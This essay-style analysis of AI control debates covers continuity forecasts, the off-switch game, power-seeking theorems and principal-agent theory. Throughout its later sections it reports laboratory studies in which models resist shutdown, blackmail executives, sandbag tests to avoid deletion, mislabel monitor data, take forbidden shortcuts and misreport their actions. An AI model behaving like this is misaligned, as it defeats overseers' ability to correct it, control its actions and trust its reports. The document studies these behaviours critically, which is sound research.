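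This is a surprisingly large concession. The internet only transmits a chief executive's decisions. If controlling AI comes to mean approving whatever it recommends, the forecast could match people's job descriptions and still be wrong about who has control.

### Would danger give a warning?

Narayanan is calm about such a distant future partly because he expects AI to progress smoothly enough that dangerous behaviour will appear while AI is still weak, giving people time to respond. He called this the continuity hypothesis in his debate with Cotra.

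The hypothesis affects which policies count as safe. Narayanan would assume that every model can escape from its developer's computers and copy itself. If weak models spread, defenders can practise on small versions of the problem and build up what he calls an "immune system". Nobody will have had that practice if strict containment works until a very strong model gets out.

He thinks continuity is likely by default, and that researchers can make it more likely by measuring the right things. His other reason for believing in it is a fear that without it, policymaking would resemble taking costly precautions in case aliens land tomorrow. That fear explains why a government would want continuity, but it isn't evidence that continuity will hold.

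Continuous progress can still be too fast. The AI Futures Project also expects continuous progress, but compares it to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but unsuitable for skiing. As one measure of speed, Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete in half of their attempts has been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024.

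Suppose evaluators notice a dangerous skill three doublings before it could do serious harm. At the slower rate of one doubling every seven months, people have 21 months to respond. At the faster rate of one every three to four months, they have nine to twelve, which is little time for a legislature to act. Dangerous skills may not grow at the same rate as software skills, but faster growth can shorten the warning time like this without any sudden jump in ability.

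Narayanan was unusually willing to say what would change his mind. Some of his answers concern the speed limits, and others concern the hope that there will be a warning.

| What people might observe | What it would count against | Narayanan's response |
|---|---|---|
| Training on games carries over to open-ended tasks | The claim that AI must learn slowly from real use | Very much a point against it |
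| A small team builds a reliable shopping agent, even a slow and expensive one | The claim that today's methods cannot make agents reliable | "Super convincing" |
| More capable AI helps cyberattackers more than defenders | The hope that defences will keep up | Perhaps a reason to consider where to brake |
| AI companies rapidly let AI lead teams and move large sums | The claim that the outside world will feel effects gradually | Would substantially change his views |
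| The first trial finds that AI can guide schoolchildren through making smallpox | The expectation of a warning | Might accept some form of pause, if it would work |

The smallpox result would most clearly refute the continuity hypothesis if nobody had seen an earlier sign. But Narayanan also said that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be that people had not done enough of the right measurement. Because that answer could explain away any surprise, a fair test would require researchers to choose their measurements in advance. The hypothesis would fail if a system passed them and then behaved dangerously at full strength.

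In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of the AI company Anthropic. According to Williams, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks, or standard tests, at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably caused most of the current acceleration. This is less than AI leading teams and moving money, but it fits Cotra's fear that change will build up inside AI companies first. However, outsiders were able to measure the change and publish the result, which is the safeguard both Cotra and Narayanan wanted.

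### Where the two camps agree

A year before that assessment, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had co-written *AI 2027*. They agreed that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) arrives. They defined strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt, act on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply.

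Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, things would not be normal at all, and their view would have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think strong AGI cannot be developed in a laboratory alone and would require long interaction with the real world. Their view therefore covers only the period before strong AGI, and much of their dispute with the AI Futures Project is over how soon that period will end.

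The agreement on alignment is harder to reconcile with the comparison to electricity. All five expect AI systems to remain misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that evaluations do not detect. They recommend treating every system as possibly misaligned and never giving it enough power to cause a catastrophe. Electricians take precautions against faults, but they have no reason to suspect that the current behaves differently during an inspection. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that "normal" describes how people should respond to AI, and that banks and armies already protect themselves against their own staff. The AI Futures researchers accept such controls for weaker systems but expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

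All five oppose giving current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems, including technology companies and government decision-making. An agent that stops housing support on its own would probably count as having such control. Narayanan's support for this rule is consistent with his relaxed answer about chief executives, because the rule covers only current AI. But the rule doesn't specify when it should lapse, and a company under competitive pressure is likely to decide rather early that it no longer applies.

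Some of the shared forecasts soon looked outdated. The statement says that before strong AGI, AI will mostly function as a tool and will be unable to work autonomously for long periods. If the length of software tasks that AI could complete doubled every three to four months, it grew between eightfold and sixteenfold in the following year. The five also expected that AI would still not be discovering new science independently in early 2029. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Because a person took part, the forecast still holds if read strictly, but it now looks cautious.

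### What "normal" leaves out

Some people who doubt that superintelligence is coming also dislike the word "normal". Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, sympathised with Narayanan and Kapoor's essay but worried that "normal" implies AI will behave in ways people understand from earlier technologies. Farrell, in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), finds that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about AI's social consequences.

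Farrell's alternative builds on a 2025 article in *Science* that he wrote with Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans. They argued that large AI models are cultural and social technologies that condense the written and visual culture many people have produced into a form others can use. They compared this with what markets do for the economy, what bureaucracies do for society and what print once did for language.

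This supports continuity but changes what there is to worry about. Farrell argues that even electricity spread slowly because societies had to reorganise themselves around it, and people fought over who would benefit. Slow adoption of AI may therefore be a long political struggle in which some people lose badly. Control also becomes a matter of who runs the technology and whose knowledge it leaves out. If the benefits agent summarises a tenant's letter and drops the detail that matters, the office has a problem that bureaucracies had long before AI.

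The comparison between AI and print is most convincing for the information that models contain. Books and libraries don't carry out the plans they contain, so the history of print offers little guidance about an AI agent that revises a plan and starts sending emails.

### The position in November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor revised parts of their view in September 2026, after that summer's agent incidents, and restated it in November with Rishi Bommasani when they announced a new research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still hold that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than how fast its capabilities improve.

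Kapoor and colleagues sort views of AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between that potential and its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Some of the industry's strongest critics share that view, which is why they focus on slowing AI down. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the potential and the obstacles seriously, and they want to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

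Narayanan and Kapoor have come to give more attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. In the 2025 guide, they explained that they seldom discussed it because outside obstacles would remain, but conceded that achieving it would make it more likely that they were wrong. By November 2026, their research programme included measuring progress towards it. In their first tests, leading AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks.

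The Riemann proof fits that pattern, since a computer can check a proof. The gap is less reassuring about loss of control, because breaking into a computer also has an easily checked result. Williams reports that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software in 2026. An agent that writes poor research papers could still be very good at getting past the permissions meant to limit its power.

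Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks none of their arguments is decisive. He argues that, at most, they show that people who expect superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale, and that the best of them do not challenge the predicted direction. He is also cautious because of the forecasting record. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with a proven record gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025.

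Narayanan and Kapoor could accept nearly all of this, because they have long said that a breakthrough in capability should not change anyone's mind about adoption. A harder problem for them is that the obstacles they study also protect people. Clinical trials, for example, delay useful drugs but also catch dangerous ones. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether drug testing could be faster, perhaps by using more computer simulation, which would benefit patients. But they expect society to have time to adapt to AI partly because institutions are slow, so each reform that speeds one up reduces that time.

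## Why might an AI agent work against the people who gave it a task?

Narayanan and Kapoor count on people having time to correct AI systems. On the discontinuity view, an AI agent can make correction harder. The benefits office's fixed program doesn't react when an engineer rewrites a line of it, but an agent that plans can take the engineer into account. If the manager is about to switch the agent off with half the backlog still open, the shutdown is an obstacle to its task, just as a missing lease or a locked database would be.

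An AI agent can work against the people who gave it a task, even if nobody built in a survival instinct, if it foresees that being switched off would make it fail and it chooses actions by their expected results. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly tested whether real systems meet these conditions.

### From fetching coffee to resisting control

According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a robot indifferent to its own life and death must avoid death if dying would stop it from reaching its goal. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, put it more briefly: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

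Bostrom generalised the point in 2012 under the name instrumental convergence. An action is instrumental to a goal if it helps achieve it, and convergently instrumental if it helps achieve many different goals, as earning money does for people. Bostrom expected a wide range of intelligent agents to protect themselves and gather resources, whatever their final goals were.

This argument doesn't explain why an agent would have the wrong goal in the first place. Later versions look for the explanation in training. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 paper on superintelligent agents by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which argued that training systems to maximise reward could produce misaligned agents that adopt self-preservation as a subgoal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further in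 their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems more than they design them, so nobody can choose what goals a system will end up with. They conclude that a superintelligent system with almost any goals would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, spell out the steps between imperfect training and resistance to correction. A trained model falls short of the ideal one by the sum of three errors:

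- Approximation error, because the model cannot represent the ideal behaviour.
- Estimation error, because the training data are only a sample of the world.
- Optimisation error, because training stops before it finds the best settings.

None of these three can be negative, so a model meets its objective perfectly only if all of them are zero, which never happens in practice. The objective also only approximates what the developers wanted. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once people try hard to optimise it. For example, the office's count of closed files tracks good service until an agent starts maximising it. Maier and colleagues argue that under enough optimisation pressure, the measure can lose all connection to the intention. Since restrictions reduce an agent's performance, the same pressure would favour agents that resist them.

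The early steps are hard to deny, but they do not establish the conclusion, since a training course for clerks also falls short of its objective. Maier and colleagues argue that optimisation should be limited because nobody can tell in advance which shortfalls are harmless and which are fatal. They do not show that ordinary errors lead to collapse. Their argument is a reasonable case for caution, but the prediction that agents will resist correction still depends on instrumental convergence.

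### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the coffee argument into a game between a robot and a human. The robot can act at once without consulting the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

Suppose the benefits agent plans to close a batch of old files. It sees a 0.6 probability that the files are no longer needed and a 0.4 probability that they belong to people still waiting for help. Closing them is worth +10 to the office in the first case and −10 in the second, so acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the agent instead waits for a supervisor who never makes mistakes, the supervisor will allow the closure in the first case and stop it in the second, so waiting is worth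 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The agent gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone, because the supervisor knows which case is true and the agent doesn't.

Real supervisors make mistakes. If the supervisor is right with probability *r*, waiting is worth 0.6 × *r* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *r*) × 10, or 10*r* − 4. This exceeds 2, the value of acting without waiting, only if *r* is above 0.6. Waiting is worth 5 if the supervisor is right 90% of the time, but only 1 if the supervisor decides by coin toss, in which case the agent does better by ignoring the supervisor.

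The threshold equals the agent's own confidence whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size and the agent thinks its plan is more likely good than bad. If *p* is the probability the agent gives to its plan being good, and *r* is the probability that the supervisor is right, the agent will wait only when *r* > *p*. An agent that is 95% sure of its plan will therefore wait only for a supervisor who is right more than 95% of the time, even if the agent's confidence is unjustified. Suppose the agent is 95% sure of plans that are good only 60% of the time. It will override the supervisor who is right 90% of the time, and the office will get 2 on average instead of 5.

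Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, a robot never gains by disabling its off switch if the human is perfectly rational, and that a robot certain of its objective should leave the switch alone only if the human is perfectly rational. They accept that deference can be a mistake. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too unsure of what people want will defer so often that it is of little use to them.

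The reassuring half of the result assumes that the robot wants only what is good for the human. Suppose instead that the agent's aim is to close files, and closing the batch is worth +10 to it whether or not anyone is still waiting. Acting at once is then worth 10, while waiting for the perfect supervisor, who allows the plan only 60% of the time, is worth 6. The supervisor who raised the well-meaning agent's expected payoff by 4 lowers this agent's by 4. The game therefore describes well what designers should aim for, but they cannot use it to check whether their training has achieved it.

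### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some sceptics suspected that talk of machines seeking power only projects human instincts onto them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, answered with a proof that needs no instincts. They model the world as a set of states with possible moves between them. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal agent makes the moves that collect the most reward. The power of a state *s* is how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

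POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can achieve starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward it gets for being in *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two lasting states picks the better one, so its power is the average of the higher of two draws, 2/3. With nine lasting states to choose from, its power is 9/10. If an agent that cares about the long run can choose between shutdown and those nine states, each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best for only one reward function in ten.

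Turner and colleagues prove this kind of result for any environment with a certain symmetry, where everything the agent could do after one choice has a copy among the things it could do after another. Environments where someone can shut the agent down often have this symmetry. A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the results from perfect agents to any that choose by the expected value of outcomes. In the arcade game Pac-Man, one of its examples, staying alive for at least one more step is best under most reward functions.

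The argument is weakest where it relies on "most reward functions", because developers do not pick a model's goals at random. They can reward a model for stopping when asked, and if that reward is large enough, shutting down is optimal. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real systems would seek power, and they leave the connection between optimal agents and trained ones to later work.

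In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects to inferring catastrophe from such theorems. He argues that an agent may be unlikely to pursue power even if power is useful for many goals, and that it may pursue some power without disempowering humanity. For example, Pac-Man seeks power in the theorems' sense just by surviving for another second.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow grants that goals might be random and works out what decision theory then implies. He finds that rational agents would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and keep more options open. He finds no such tendency towards the other goals on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concludes that the argument supports predictions of catastrophe weakly at best. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study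 of a method that trains models on tasks with checkable answers, sensibly argues that such critiques don't remove the safety concern but change what evidence is needed to support it.

Both objections weaken the prediction of extinction more than the modest claim that agents could be hard to correct. An agent could be difficult to retrain even if it only prefers to keep its goals and its options. Researchers can test whether actual agents behave this way.

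### Blackmail and sabotage in the laboratory

In the best-known test, Anthropic researchers in 2025 placed each of 16 leading models in a simulated company, where it handled email and learned that it was about to be replaced. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on commands to halt AI agents, leading models blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. In a deliberately extreme variant, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

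Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether AI models would allow a shutdown. In more than 100,000 trials, they gave 13 models simple tasks and announced a shutdown before the work was finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of trials, even when instructed to allow it.

These rates measure what models do when they have few other options. Uuk and colleagues point out that the blackmail scenario made harm the only way for a model to preserve its goal, which may have turned the test into a puzzle with one solution. In a follow-up to the shutdown test, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda attributed much of the resistance to ambiguous instructions, since the models had been told both to finish and to stop. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage in most models but did not eliminate it.

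Models may also have recognised the tests. Zhang, Li and colleagues note in *SurvAIval* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55.1% of the time when it had described the scenario as real, but only 6.5% of the time when it had called it a test. Because the runs were grouped by the model's own descriptions, other differences between them could explain part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that artificial tests could understate the danger.

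*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) later reran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage, and found no blackmail. In all 48 runs across the two scenarios, the models either refused or ran out of space while refusing. Developers may have fixed the problem, or the models may have learned the published scenarios. These runs can't show which explanation is right, and the paper recommends harder and less public tests.

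Other researchers tested the same threat with different tasks. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), an agent managed a company's accounts properly until it faced shutdown. Agents then faked profit reports and denied it when confronted, according to *The Law of Stop*. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a cleaner design without a crisis. A model sees the same performance figures twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement, and recommends which to keep. An unbiased model would give the same answer both times. Models were most likely to change their recommendation when the replacement was less than two percentage points better, because the small difference made either choice easiest to justify.

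### Ordinary work with the honest route closed

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven mundane, office-like computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules forbade in most versions of the task. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

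Each task came in eight versions, which let the researchers see what led the models to take shortcuts. Blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling the models that success was critical changed nothing. When the rules permitted the shortcut but it no longer helped with the task, its use fell by 7.6 percentage points. The models broke the rules when doing so was useful, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, on a small scale.

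In the budget task, a model called GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took them from another team. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. A few of the models that took shortcuts also misdescribed them, and one reported that the finance department had approved an unauthorised transfer. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, reminding the models of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4.

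Zhang and colleagues tested decisions about the agent itself, rather than the tempting shortcuts that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested. In each episode, a simulated person asked the agent to accept shutdown, hand over to a replacement, give up access or report its own error, and then left it to act. The researchers counted any action to prevent, delay or reverse such a step as self-preservation, without making claims about the agent's intentions. They ran 15 models through 6,944 episodes and found self-preservation in 26.4%. In 70% of the self-preservation cases, the requested step never happened.

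Self-preservation rates varied widely by model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed self-preservation in 64% of episodes and its Gemini 4 Argon in 4%. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61%, but in 43% of its cases it had handed the decision back to the person, which the researchers counted as delay because the person had delegated it. By the logic of the off-switch game, handing the decision back is often right, so the overall rate probably overstates the problem somewhat. The cases that are harder to excuse made up 35% of the total. In these, the agent promised to take the step but never did, so someone who read only the conversation would have thought it had complied.

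Four matched pairs of scenarios kept the decision the same and changed who would bear its cost.

| What the agent has to do | Rate in one version | Rate in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Take a short knowledge test | 24% answer wrongly on purpose when a high score means replacement and deletion | 5% when the score has no such consequence |
| Label data for a lie detector | 21% mislabel when it will monitor the agent itself | 7% when it will monitor another agent or an employee |
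| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | 54% show self-preservation when the memory holds a clinic's only copy of its notes | 10% when it doesn't |
| Carry out a cost cut | 51% resist when the cut removes the agent | 64% when it removes an ordinary tool |

The behaviour in the first two rows looks like self-interest. In the other two, the agents seem to be protecting patients or the job, and an agent that cared only about itself would be unlikely to do what the last row describes. The remedies also differ. Restricting an agent instead of deleting it halved the share of episodes in which it blocked the step, from 24% to 12%, and no other change the researchers tried reduced the cases where agents cited their own fate. Cases where agents cited the task fell when the work was less likely to fail without them. An office that wants to retire an agent smoothly might therefore start by arranging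 who will take over its work.

### How far the evidence goes

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy oneself. Three of the researchers rated how well each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and applied outside the laboratory. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. No study scored well on applying outside the laboratory.

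The review had only two studies of self-preservation to draw on, both built around artificial crises, and it could not rule out that the models were playing a role. It also cites a warning by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, who compare this research to the ape language studies of the 1970s, when scientists read too much into what chimpanzees signed. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out *Instrumental Choices* and *SurvAIval*, each of which answers part of the complaint about artificial crises. Tests of the most dangerous abilities may always be open to that complaint, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape would itself be reckless.

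Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to combine such measurements into a forecast. They scored 13 models from 0 to 1 on misaligned motive, capability to do harm and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores to reflect the idea that all three must be present. For example, a hypothetical model with scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4 gets 0.112. Lowering its motive score to 0.1 reduces the result to 0.028, even though the model is just as capable. The actual scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

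These scores had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the models completed a harmful task undetected in 400 simulated cases. That is impressive for tests that take few resources to run, but 13 models is a small sample, and the correlation fell to 0.57 when the researchers compared individual scenarios. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities but very different failure rates, so greater capability does not by itself make a model fail more often. In several of the published examples, the instructions included the harmful aim, so a model that followed them showed obedience as much as misalignment. The simulations are therefore less informative about where bad motives come from.

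### Are the models only continuing a story?

That weakness leads to an objection that, if correct, would undercut much of the laboratory evidence. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a computer science student at Oxford, deny that the blackmail experiments or the break-in at Hugging Face show AI going rogue. They argue that it is contradictory to fear a machine that is clever enough to overpower humanity but cannot notice when its instructions have become absurd.

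A chess engine does not evaluate whether a game is worth winning, and it doesn't need to, because every situation it can meet is a legal position. In the open world, plans fail in unexpected ways, and people respond by reconsidering whether the plan made sense. Chiang called this "insight". Archer and Suhendra say that language models lack it. They describe the models as "plot extenders", which continue a story that the context has already begun but cannot take responsibility for it.

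The blackmail experiment fits this account well. A machine learns that an executive plans to replace it and that it has the means to blackmail him, a setup familiar from thrillers. The budget task fits less well, because it contains no story about a machine fighting for survival, and the models' behaviour depended on whether the official route worked. One could answer that a resourceful worker getting the job done is also a familiar plot. A familiar plot could also explain the knowledge test, since only one version contains the threat of deletion. But an account that can explain any result after the fact is of little help to a manager who wants to know what an agent will do.

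The supposed contradiction also depends on treating understanding and caring as the same thing. Bostrom argued in a 2012 paper that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. An agent might be able to explain exactly why the manager would object to its surplus document requests and still send them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed 83 cases in which an agent took a shortcut to get its task done, and in 69 of them the agent had first opened the relevant policy. Opening the policy doesn't prove that the agent understood it, but ignorance of the rule seems an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.5 did stop when its plan failed, regardless of what was happening inside it.

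A machine can cause harm without having aims of its own, as Wiener's bottle factory illustrates, and the team lost 500 credits whether or not the agent had such aims. But aims would affect how well people could correct the agent. If an agent resists because of the situation it is in, people can change the situation by providing clearer instructions, an honest route that works or a less drastic penalty. If it carries a stable aim from one situation to the next, those changes might only postpone the conflict, and the agent might behave well during a test to further that aim.

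Most of the evidence so far suggests that AI agents work against users because of the situation they are in. How often they do so varies greatly with wording, permissions and blocked routes, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct sign of coherent planning against users. But their study was unlikely to detect a long-term plan, because the tasks were short and the agents had no lasting memory.

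### The employee who hides a mistake

People who resist correction rarely have grand aims either. Suppose a clerk at the benefits office discovers that she has stopped payments to forty households by mistake. She wants to keep her job, so she may put off telling anyone or write a report that leaves out her own part, even though she has nothing against the households.

Zhang and colleagues tested a very similar case in which a hospital pharmacy agent must file a safety report about its own faulty dose checks, knowing that the report will get it deactivated. Of the nine types of decision they tested, reporting one's own fault produced the second-highest rate of self-preservation, behind giving up access or computing power. Agents that had to assess themselves or advise on whether to keep them were often not fully honest. 65% of the self-preserving cases were covert, and checks of which tools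 the agent had used caught only about a quarter of them.

Institutions don't let clerks audit their own files, and some hospitals promise not to punish staff who report errors promptly. Replacing deletion with a restriction applies the same remedy to software. It worked about as well as someone who thinks AI only speeds up what institutions already do could hope.

In one field study that Zhang and colleagues cite, people put nearly three times as much money into an honesty box when the notice above it showed a pair of eyes. But when Zhang and colleagues made the consequences worse for an agent seen protecting itself, the share of episodes in which it blocked the step did not change significantly. Much office supervision works because people behave better when someone might be watching, so a manager who relies on that effect with an agent will probably have to monitor it more.

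## What changes when an institution delegates decisions to AI agents?

Few employers can watch their staff all day, so they also rely on incentives that work without supervision, such as wages and the fear of losing them. Economists study these arrangements as the principal-agent problem, in which the principal is whoever delegates the work and the agent is whoever does it, usually a human. The problem arises because the agent wants something slightly different from what the principal wants and knows more about the work. For example, a legislature wants every eligible household to get support, while the clerk who handles applications may also want less work. Only the clerk has read the file, so the legislature cannot easily tell whether a refusal was careful or lazy.

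### Pay, dismissal, reputation and law

Pay can align a delegate's interests with the principal's. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a delegate who would privately gain from one project while the principal would profit from another. If the delegate earns a bonus whenever the principal profits, and the bonus is worth more than the private gain, the delegate will recommend the project that profits the principal.

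A bonus does not motivate an AI agent. The closest equivalent is the reward that developers give during training, but that happens before the office buys the agent, and an office manager cannot renegotiate it. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) point out in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that this has some advantages. Once developed, an AI system needs no incentive to make an effort. It also need not be risk-averse, whereas an employer who ties a person's income to results has to compensate that person for the risk of bad years. The difficulty is instead in setting the objective, because somebody must put what the employer wants into a form the machine can use.

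An institution can switch off an AI agent more easily than it can dismiss an employee, since it doesn't have to give notice, but the threat of shutdown is less useful than the threat of dismissal. An agent that is indifferent to shutdown will not work harder to avoid it, and one that is not indifferent may hide its abilities. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, some agents hid theirs when a high score would have led to their deletion.

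An AI agent's reputation belongs mostly to its maker, whereas a clerk's follows the clerk from job to job. The maker sells the same model to thousands of offices, so it has good reason to avoid a scandal. But it also replaces its models often, and the old model's good record is only limited evidence about the new one. The law has a similar problem, because it cannot punish software. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) adds that the usual way of finding fault assumes human actors, decisions made one after another, and traceable causes.

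How well these remedies work on the agent's makers and owners depends on how much those people know about what it is doing.

### Who really decides

Aghion and Tirole's theory centers on this kind of knowledge. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A country's president has formal authority over the executive branch but real authority over only a few of its decisions.

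In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and a delegate can choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates, and at least one of them would be disastrous. The principal has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and the delegate has probability *e*. An informed principal picks the project it prefers. An uninformed principal does better to approve whatever an informed delegate proposes, because a blind choice could be the disastrous one. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. The delegate has real authority when only the delegate is informed, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

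Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a supervisor at the benefits office may overrule any decision and has time to review 50 a day, picked at random. With probability 0.9, a review gives the supervisor enough information to judge the decision, so at 100 decisions a day *E* is 0.9 × 50/100, or 0.45. If the delegate understands a case with probability 0.95, the delegate has real authority over (1 − 0.45) × 0.95, or about 52%, of the decisions.

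| Decisions a day | Chance that the supervisor is informed (*E*) | Share of decisions over which the delegate has real authority |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 45% | 52% |
| 300 | 15% | 81% |
| 5,000 | 0.9% | 94% |

The supervisor makes 45 informed decisions a day in every row and always keeps the right to overrule. The calculation would be the same if the delegate were human, so a defender of the continuity view could fairly cite it as support. But deciding 5,000 claims a day would take 200 clerks working at their usual pace, and an office of that size would have more than one supervisor. An AI agent could decide as many claims without anyone thinking to hire a second supervisor.

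Whether losing real authority is harmful depends on what Aghion and Tirole call congruence, which is how much the delegate's favourite project is worth to the principal compared with the best one. If congruence is 0.9, going from 100 to 5,000 decisions a day lowers the average value of a decision from 92% of the best possible to 86%. If it is 0.2, the average falls from 55% to 20%. Until somebody measured the results, an office could stop checking most decisions and hardly notice the difference, whether its agent was well or badly aligned.

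The model also assumes that the delegate's favourite project is never worse for the principal than doing nothing. An uninformed supervisor who suspects that some proposals do real damage has no reason to approve them all. Another assumption is that a delegate who knows nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing. At 5,000 decisions a day there would be about 250 cases that neither side understands, and an AI agent that drafts a confident letter in such a case would break that assumption.

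Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-run firm always overloads its bosses. Busy bosses can rarely overrule their staff, which gives the staff a reason to investigate and develop good proposals. The firm loses some control but gains initiative. An AI agent doesn't need this incentive, so an institution that overloads the agent's supervisor loses control without gaining initiative. On this reasoning, institutions should check AI agents more closely than they check people they trust equally. But they are tempted to check agents less, because they buy them partly to save on supervision.

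Economists noticed that supervisors can be overloaded before there were AI agents to supervise. The slides *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) assume that people's judgment gets worse as they must monitor more situations. Beyond a certain number, machine authority replaces human oversight.

### A better machine and a sleepier worker

Athey and colleagues adapted Aghion and Tirole's model so that the AI system works for the principal and the human worker is the delegate. *E* is the AI's chance of finding the principal's best project, and *e* is the effort the worker puts into investigating. They worry that workers whose AI usually makes the choice will "fall asleep at the wheel".

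The worker's effort, *e*, depends on who has the final say. If the AI has it, the worker's investigation matters only when the AI finds nothing, so in the simplest version of the model *e* = 1 − *E*, where *E* is the probability that the AI finds something. If the worker has it, *e* = 1 − β*E*, where β measures how much the worker likes the AI's choice compared with the worker's own favourite. With *E* at 0.8 and β at 0.5, effort is 0.2 under the AI's authority and 0.6 under the worker's. A more capable AI lowers effort in both cases.

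A mediocre AI can therefore be worse than none. Suppose the worker's choices are worth 80% as much to the principal as the best ones, and the AI has the final say. Without AI, the office gets 80% of the best possible value. With an AI that finds the answer half the time, it gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 70%, because the worker makes half the effort and gets to choose half as often. The AI has to succeed more than 75% of the time before the office gains anything. Athey and colleagues describe an "antagonistic" AI, which its owner deliberately biases towards choices the workers dislike so that they stay alert. A ministry seems unlikely to request such a system in a tender.

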